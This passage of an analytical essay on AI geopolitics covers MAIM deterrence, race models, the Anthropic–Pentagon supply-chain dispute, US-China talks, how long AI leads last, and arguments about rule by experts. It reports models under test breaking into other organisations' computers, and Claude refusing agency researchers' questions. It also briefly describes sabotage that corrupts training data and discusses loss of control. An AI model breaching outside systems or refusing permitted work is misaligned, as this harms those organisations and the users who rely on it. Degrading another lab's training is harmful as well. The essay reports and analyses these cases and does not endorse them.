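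They describe attacks that escalate, beginning with spying. Insiders or hackers could then corrupt the training data or quietly degrade the model, so that months of computing produce a disappointing result. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, and then missile strikes. Defence is difficult. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

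The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on when to act. A missile attack on a city is unmistakable, but AI becomes dangerous gradually, inside companies that also serve ordinary customers, and there is no agreed point at which a state should intervene. A state might start a crisis over a routine commercial advance, or wait so long that it may no longer be able to act. To address this, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections and a clearly communicated escalation ladder. But inspections require rivals to cooperate, and MAIM was supposed to work without lengthy treaty negotiations.

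Sabotage may also only delay an AI project, because engineers can repeat a spoiled training run. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Stuxnet didn't end Iran's nuclear programme. Repeated or open attacks on a nuclear power could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would also make a crisis in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war. It cites critics including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that MAIM needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence.

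In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that MAIM already described the situation between the AI powers, but this is hard to test. American companies have since trained several more generations of models, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026 after accidents of their own, not because of known foreign sabotage. A defender of the theory could reply that nobody has yet made an open bid for monopoly, or that sabotage may have gone unnoticed because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons. Because the theory fits all these possibilities, it does little to help a government predict what its rival will do next year. It is more convincing as a warning that a rival might respond.

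### The Manhattan Trap

Three months earlier, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had criticised the same kind of project on different grounds. It responded to advocates of a race, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had just recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence.

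Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the race to superintelligence. One is that the first state to have it gets a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the system must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other is that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.

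If all this is true, China's leaders know that an American project threatens their country's survival, and they may risk a limited attack to stop it. The United States could avoid that danger only if China didn't understand the stakes, which contradicts the assumptions; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely for something so large; or if China expected to win, in which case America might lose. Even if the project escaped attack, its developers would have to control a hastily built system that, by assumption, could defeat a great power's armed forces. If they succeeded, whoever ran the system would have extraordinary power at home, which could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to defend.

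The argument that a race is very dangerous is good, but the argument that it is self-defeating is weaker. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and their assumptions mainly concern how much damage it would do. China might also decide not to attack, for fear of nuclear retaliation. A leader willing to gamble could accept every step of the argument and still race. Hendrycks and colleagues think that leaders might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were losing to an enemy. By comparison, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

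Whether cooperation is possible depends on how leaders rank the outcomes. Katzke and Futerman say leaders face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. For example, mutual restraint might be worth 4 to a state, racing alone 3, a race between both 1, and holding back while the other races 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is better when p is above one half, so inspections can prevent a race if they raise each side's confidence in the other's restraint above that level.

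But if a leader thinks that winning alone is worth 6, racing is worth 1 + 5p, which is more than 4p however trustworthy the rival is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the leader would race even if certain that the rival would not. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a victory would be safe and lasting enough to be worth more than mutual restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

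Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a bid for monopoly, but they expect a moratorium to fail without the threat of force, because armies want the abilities it would forbid. Katzke and Futerman have more faith in verification. They argue that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because the project would not be part of the wider economy. That is doubtful in 2026, when the companies closest to the frontier sell their models to millions of customers and also use AI to develop later models. A superintelligence project might therefore look like an ordinary company until quite late.

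The case against racing doesn't apply to every government that wants a lead. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to build one decisive system.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American government depends on companies for the best AI models, and those companies can attach conditions. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, under a special usage policy. In September it asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

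According to the summary of the later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth (the administration's title is secretary of war) gave Amodei three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

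The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and two courts reached different results. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. In August a federal judge in California struck down the Pentagon's use of it, finding that the department had punished Anthropic for its views. The other law covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under that law. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

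The evidence about Claude was modest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and they gave the government the benefit of the doubt on unclear points of law. Their ruling therefore doesn't prove that Claude would have failed soldiers in combat. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law also required malicious intent.

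The majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain the military even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. A developer can train a model to refuse orders, which an arms manufacturer can't do with a rifle. A government that wants to be sure a model will obey therefore has a reason to control its training as well as its use.

Hegseth did not need to go that far. The ruling lets the Pentagon drop Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't force Anthropic to change the model, and it doesn't stop other agencies from buying it. Several companies have similarly capable frontier models, so the Pentagon could also lose one supplier and still have good AI. If one developer were far ahead, its refusal would hurt the government much more, and officials would be more tempted to compel the developer to cooperate.

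The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

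### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The one-page document commits them to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems, have an internal team check those controls, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In American government documents, the phrase therefore covers all AI, not just AI far beyond human ability.

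Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies avoided stricter rules for now, and the president got public commitments from firms he doesn't want to slow down.

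The government kept other ways to pressure the companies. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and its chairman is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump created in October to coordinate policy. On 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January as well. The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, but the accord still sets no penalty for breaking it.

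### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

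On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent defended the American position by saying that keeping American developers ahead was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. This is a good example of the security dilemma, because an American official can regard the chip limits as protection while a Chinese official sees a rival trying to keep China weak.

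According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI risks and for AI always to remain under human control. But VOA found that neither side had put the military understanding in a written statement. Neither government can learn what the other is training from a promise about battlefield decisions, and each would need to know that before it could safely slow down.

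## How long does a lead in AI last, and can it become lasting power?

Companies and governments spend so much to gain a lead in AI partly because they expect it to last. They will take greater risks if they think more depends on winning.

### Racing for first place

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model how much safety competing teams would give up to be first. They assume that the first true AI will be so powerful that only the winner matters. Each team has a capability, c, for building AI and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

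A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its safety just below s − d. Overtaking is then worth about s − d, the probability that the follower's AI would succeed. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by the value of a rival's success, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower overtakes if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore stays in front by setting its safety at d/e, or at 1 if d is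 larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. The same lead gives a risk of 60% if enmity is 0.5 and 20% if it is 0.25. Once enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

With more teams, the gap between the best two tends to be smaller, so the leader has less room for caution. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

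| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capability is dangerous here because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams cut precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

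In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were close to total ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Public rankings now show developers roughly where their rivals stand, which makes the race more dangerous according to their theory. But governments and voters need the same information to notice that a company is becoming too powerful.

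The race model's weakest assumption is that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI arms race* suggests that teams have some reason to be safe anyway, because an AI has to be safe in some respects to work in the real world. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 fits this view, since an AI that its developer considers too risky to release won't win many customers. The race model also has no regulator and no second round, and every team in it dislikes every other team equally.

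The calculation covers only accidents, so a winner who uses a perfectly working AI to rule everybody else counts as a success. The danger of being ruled appears only in e. Teams that expect the winner to rule them will have a high e, so the fear of concentrated power makes an accident more likely. Merging teams into joint projects, one of the remedies that Armstrong and colleagues propose, would reduce the risk of an accident but leave fewer organisations able to check the winner.

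### Outgrowing the world

A lead might also become dominance without a single decisive invention. Suppose a country produces 25% of the world's output, roughly the American share, and AI lets its economy grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at one third and grows by about 26% a year (1.30/1.03 ≈ 1.26), so the country passes half of world output in about 5 years and reaches 99% in about 25.

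In this example, the rest of the world would be about twice as rich after 25 years as at the start, but the leader would be more than 600 times as rich and could outspend all its rivals combined on weapons, research or bribes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes this as a possible route to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose to. The leader could take this route without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

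Growth of 30% a year has no precedent in a large economy. China averaged about 10% in its fastest decades, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AI that can do most human work to speed growth up much. The example also depends on the leader growing faster than everyone else. If everyone grew by 30%, the leader would still have 25% of world output after a century.

A self-described speculative essay from Forethought gives a reason the difference might persist. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots did all the work, it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy grew, so a bigger country would grow faster than a smaller one with the same technology.

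For example, suppose that a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, and that one country has twice the output of another. The larger country starts by growing at 10% a year and the smaller at 5%. After five years the larger has three times the output of the smaller, and after nine years eleven times. In the tenth year the formula gives infinite output, so physical limits must slow growth before then.

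### Trade, copying and limited resources

Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. If countries trade freely, the larger trading bloc has the advantage, so the other 75% of the world economy could outgrow an isolated America. To pull away, the leader would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take America to about 70%. America and its allies together already have more than half.

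No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips pass through factories in many countries, and if the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Forethought considers a case in which a sudden break cuts output to a third on all sides, but argues that a leader with more than half of world output would still be ahead. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms of trade. A government might accept a few years of slower growth in exchange for permanent dominance if it expected to survive them.

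Copying is a bigger obstacle. If the rest of the world in the example above learns enough from the leader to grow by 15% a year instead of 3%, the leader takes 9 years to pass half of world output and 46 to reach 99%. If the others learn enough to match the leader's growth rate after two years, the leader's share stops rising at about 35%.

Rivals can copy a leader in many ways. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Rivals can also train their models on the answers a leading model gives customers, and take apart any robot they can buy. Selling AI services abroad could spread capability too. AI companies would make more money by doing so, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the leading country. For example, American AI might teach German workers to build better robots in German factories, which would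 leave Germany with the robots.

To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks the most likely case is an American-led alliance that extends today's chip export limits to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in Washington might also do it, because it could ignore the companies' objections.

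A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying once AI systems do the research. No human employee would then know the secrets, so none could sell or leak them, and the commenter thinks it won't be hard to stop the AI systems from leaking them. That would remove an important way to copy, but rivals could still learn from products on sale. The commenter's confidence about AI systems is also hard to reconcile with the summer of 2026, when models under test at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

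Resources limit growth too. If the leader in the example ran short of energy or metals after ten years and slowed to 3%, it would have about 77% of world output, but other countries could still oppose it. Forethought expects a leader that reaches the limits of technology to stop growing and other countries to catch up. The leader could avoid this by claiming new resources while it was ahead, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. However, a country with 60% of the world economy might get only 60% of those resources, and rivals who saw what was at stake would try to stop it from taking more. The essay deliberately leaves out military responses, the most obvious option for a threatened nuclear power to consider.

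A single company would have a harder task than a country. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and would then have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world owns, about $400 trillion's worth, before a competitor caught up. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Forethought estimated a doubling time of one year for the period just after AI can do most human work. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had first improved itself rapidly. Even then, the company would need its government not to intervene while it built the means to defy that government.

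### How long leads have lasted

The leads that researchers have measured are much shorter than any of these scenarios require. Epoch AI compares closed models, which customers can use only on the developer's terms, with open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. It scores both on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average lag was three months.

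The true lag may be longer, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* uses private tests, whose questions are kept secret, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But people who run private tests often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and if the hosted versions perform worse than the originals, the post's comparison exaggerates the gap.

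First place has changed often as well. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI no model has come close since. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These figures are for models, so a company that replaced its own best model would have led for longer than either model did.

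These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that a small lead already grows by itself. If it did, the same company should have moved further ahead with each generation, and free models should have fallen far behind. In the growth example, a country that was alone in growing faster for only four months would increase its share of world output from 25% to about 26.5%. Real rivals would take longer to catch up, because after downloading a model they would still have to build data centres and reorganise their factories.

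But the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI research became three times faster and the followers stayed the same number of months behind, the gap would be 24 points. The leader's models might then be able to do things that no other developer's could.

### Models that the public can't use

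Rankings cover only the models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which makes their lead look smaller than it is. A developer whose public models are two months ahead might be six months ahead internally. Nobody has published a reliable measure of this difference.

One case suggests what a few months of private access can be worth. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find weaknesses in software without human help. It gave selected partners access before the public release so they could find and fix bugs in their own software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious weaknesses in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos was released.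 The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found most of them. If it did, someone with access who wanted to attack those organisations could have found many ways in while the model was still private.

Anthropic used that period for repairs and made the model's existence public. A secret lead would be worse for everyone else, because rivals and regulators can respond only to what they know about. But a company that keeps its best model to itself earns nothing from it directly and has to fund the next one from other products or from investors. The strongest reason to give up that revenue would be that the hidden model helps to build a better one.

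### Does AI research feed on itself?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI will bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but the total thinking that AI systems can do has been growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once the AI total is comparable to the human one, research effort as a whole would start to grow at something like the AI rate. Gains would be smaller in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

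More research effort may not keep accelerating progress, because discoveries can get harder to make. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise threshold for when progress does keep accelerating. It starts from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute. Better AI increases research effort, which raises efficiency, which in turn produces better AI. If this loop is strong enough, progress accelerates even when a company adds no people or chips, known in the paper as a self-sustaining acceleration.

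Their rough calculation uses past trends. Efficiency and research effort have both tripled about every year, so doubling efficiency has taken twice the effort. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower than 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was still doubtful. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if they were right, that is only about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

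Several of these numbers could be wrong by enough to change the answer. Workers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in a wider survey by the research organisation METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A doubling over the 16 points would be only 4% per point. But a recent jump may not show up in an average over more than a year. If productivity had gone from twice to four times its old level over the last four points, the gain would have been 19% per point, well above the threshold.

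The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of threefold efficiency growth a year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. Research effort may also have grown faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own staff's coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger, and they don't rule one out in the near future. That is a fair reading, but it is a best guess with a wide margin of error in both directions.

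An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute that process needs, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other process. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and some improvements help only in very large models. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

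Progress could also accelerate in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but not in work that depends on judgement or on the physical world. The leader might then be extraordinarily good at hacking while its factories remained ordinary, so it could threaten other countries without being able to grow its economy faster than theirs.

If AI research begins to accelerate by itself, the effect on competition depends on how closely others follow. Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies with small differences in skill could end up with large differences in power. A follower that crosses the threshold for this acceleration four months after the leader would then speed up in the same way. Whether that is too late depends on what the leader can do in those four months and whether it uses them to stop the follower.

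### Leading industries or wide adoption

There are two accounts, both based on past technologies, of how a country turns a technical lead into national power. In the leading-sector theory, which the political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson developed in the 1990s, a country rises by dominating the most important new industries of its time. It invents first, earns monopoly profits while others catch up, and uses the money to build economic and military strength. People who call AI a race usually think in a similar way, with the best model and the chips behind it as the main prize.

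Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adoption matters more than invention. Some technologies, such as electricity and the computer, are useful in almost every industry but take decades to spread. In his account, the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy gains the most, even if another country invented it. To do this, it needs many competent engineers and technicians, not only a few brilliant laboratories.

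Ding supports this with three industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the largest industrial power. Ding attributes this to its use of machine tools and standard parts across many industries. The United States also trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. It didn't, Ding argues, because American businesses of all kinds adopted computers faster.

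If Ding is right, a lag of four months hardly matters, because most businesses need years to make use of a new model. Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence for this, a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. China's AI Plus programme, which sets adoption targets, looks like a policy that Ding's theory would support, while Washington's talk of unchallenged dominance fits the leading-sector theory.

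Three cases are not many, and AI may differ from electricity. Factories adopted electric motors slowly because people had to learn how to redesign the factories. An AI that could do the redesigning would need fewer trained people, so it might spread much faster, and a one-year lead would then matter more. Military uses don't need wide adoption, since a single agency could use the best hacking tools immediately.

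Ding's theory is also about the strength of whole economies, and doesn't cover who holds power inside them. Wide adoption prevents one country from monopolising the benefits of AI, but one company could still control the systems that everyone has adopted. If every hospital, factory and ministry in a country adopted AI from the same supplier, the country might become richer while the supplier gained power over all of them.

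### Does central control slow innovation?

*How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) argues that concentration weakens the countries that rely on it. When nobody knows which ideas will work, a society needs many independent people to try different ones. Central planners can organise production that is already well understood, but, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, they lack the local knowledge that scattered individuals have.

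The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first man into space, then fell behind in computers. Its planned electronics city, Zelenograd, could not match Silicon Valley, where engineers could leave one firm and start another. Frey makes a similar point about Japan, whose car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980. But about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving production processes, and the country stalled when the most important innovations moved to software. In America, competition authorities forced IBM to sell its software separately from its machines and broke up the telephone company AT&T, which made room for new companies.

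Frey sees the same danger today in both leading AI countries. In China, licences and credit go to companies with political connections. Outsiders such as DeepSeek are often more inventive but have little legal protection. In the United States, contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor slow the spread of ideas, and large technology firms buy stakes in promising start-ups.

One part of his evidence is out of date. He argued that making language models larger was not enough, and cited scores of about 5% on the ARC reasoning test after a 10,000-fold increase in size. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 97.5% for that model on the first version of the test. Large companies evidently overcame that obstacle. But they also changed how they train models, so the result doesn't show that size alone was enough.

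Monopolies can also invent things. Bell Labs created the transistor in 1947, while its parent company, AT&T, controlled most American telephones. Frey could answer that the transistor had such a large effect partly because other companies got to use it, and that a 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license its existing patents for free. A more serious difficulty is that frontier AI experiments now need so many chips that small independent groups can't try most of the ideas that matter. Automated research might also let one organisation explore thousands of ideas at once, although copies of the same model may all miss the same things.

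Frey's history also depends on the presence of faster rivals. Slow progress in computing was a problem for the Soviet Union's rulers because America was moving faster, and even so they kept a nuclear arsenal equal to America's and stayed in power for decades. A central project would probably lose ground to freer rivals over time, but if it had already disabled or absorbed them, it could innovate slowly and still rule.

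## Does knowing more give anyone the right to rule?

A company or government with a lasting lead in AI might have the power to rule everyone else, but that would not give it authority, which is a right to give others directions that they ought to follow. A mugger, for example, has power over his victim but no authority. One of the oldest ways to claim authority is to claim to know better, and the philosopher David Estlund introduced the word epistocracy for government on that basis. It covers both rule by those who know more, whether philosophers, economists or, in recent versions, AI systems, and milder systems that give them extra political power.

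Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, finds three claims in the argument for epistocracy:

1. There are better and worse answers to political questions.
2. Some people know these answers better than others do.
3. Those who know better should therefore have authority over those who know less.

Anyone who denies the first claim, that some political decisions are better than others, has no grounds to complain about an unjust law or a government of experts. The second claim is also hard to deny when it concerns individuals, since almost everyone thinks that some of their fellow citizens have terrible political judgement. Most opponents of epistocracy therefore attack the third claim. Others accept that individuals differ in political judgement, but reply that a large group can know more than its wisest members.

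### Plato's ship

Plato accepted all three claims in *The Republic*. He wrote the dialogue in about 375 BC in Athens, where citizens voted directly on laws and filled most offices by lottery. Its main speaker, Socrates, asks his friends to imagine a ship whose captain is big and strong but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer and all deny that anyone can teach it. They drug the captain, raid the stores and praise whoever helps them as a fine seaman. One man has studied the seasons, the winds and the stars, and they call him a useless "star-gazer". The captain represents the people, the sailors are democratic politicians, and the star-gazer is the philosopher.

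Plato thought that governing, like steering a ship, takes a skill that most people lack. The philosopher's skill was knowing what is truly good, which Plato thought did not depend on human opinion. A general may know how to win a war and a merchant how to get rich, but neither learns from his work whether the war is worth fighting or the wealth worth having. Plato's rulers would train from the age of 20 to 50 to learn what is good, first in mathematics, then in philosophical argument, then in lesser offices.

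Plato thought a good ruler needed more than knowledge. He argued that people who love learning care less about money, because desire, like a stream, weakens in its old channel when it is diverted into a new one. In case this was wrong, he also restricted how the guardians, the class from which the rulers come, could live. They would own no land or money, eat together like soldiers in a camp, and receive only their keep. If they ever acquired property, he warned, they would become their fellow citizens' masters instead of their allies. Later advocates of rule by experts have mostly dropped these restrictions.

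Adeimantus objects that people who spend their lives on philosophy usually turn out strange or wicked, and that even the best of them are useless. Socrates agrees. He blames the uselessness on cities that refuse to use philosophers, and the wickedness on flattery and bad education, which ruin the most gifted people. He adds that a ruined gifted person does far more harm than a mediocre one. This defends philosophy but weakens the case for philosopher-rulers, because a city that gives its most gifted people unlimited power risks terrible harm if their training fails. The sailors also can't tell a real pilot from a man who stares at the sky, so even a crew that wanted a pilot might choose the wrong one.

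Plato relied more on law in his later dialogues. In the *Statesman* he still imagined an ideal ruler who governs without fixed laws, as a doctor changes a prescription when the patient changes. But because such a ruler hardly ever appears, he thought cities did best to keep strictly to their laws. In the *Laws*, his last work, he still held that no law ranks above knowledge, but he had concluded that nobody, however knowledgeable, could hold unchecked power without becoming selfish and unjust. He therefore accepted the rule of law as second best and wanted officials to be its slaves.

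### Mill's extra votes

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and educated people to have more than one. He argued that people may make decisions that concern only themselves, however foolishly. If a decision concerns two people who disagree, one has to give way, and it seems worse for the wiser one to do so. In an election, neither opinion has to be ignored, because both can count, with more weight given to the wiser person's. Mill thought anyone might feel insulted by having no vote, but only a fool would resent a wiser person having two.

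Mill admitted that nobody could rank individuals by wisdom, but he thought it possible to rank large groups roughly. Until there was a trustworthy system of examinations, he would have used occupation as a test. He argued that an employer was on average more intelligent than a labourer because he worked with his head, and that a banker was likely to be more intelligent than a shopkeeper because he managed more complicated business. University graduates and members of the professions would also qualify. Mill rejected wealth as a test because it depends so much on luck, and he insisted on voluntary examinations through which the poorest person could earn the extra votes.

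Mill also insisted that the educated must never be able to outvote everybody else. In a town with 100 educated voters and 900 others, giving each educated voter nine votes would produce a tie, and giving them ten would break his rule. He feared that either class, with complete control, would make laws for its own benefit. He also thought that people who can't lose a vote stop listening. He wrote that the best position for anyone was to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". So Mill accepted only a weaker version of the third claim, in which knowledge entitles people to more influence but never enough to rule alone.

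The test by occupation is hard to defend even with this limit. Employers and workers disagree about strikes partly because their interests conflict, so an extra vote for employers gives their interests more weight as well as making the electorate wiser. Estlund objects more generally that educated people may share prejudices that do more harm than their education does good, and that nobody may be able to detect these prejudices in advance. An examination would not remove the problem, because people with the money and time to study would pass more often.

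### Brennan's competent electorate

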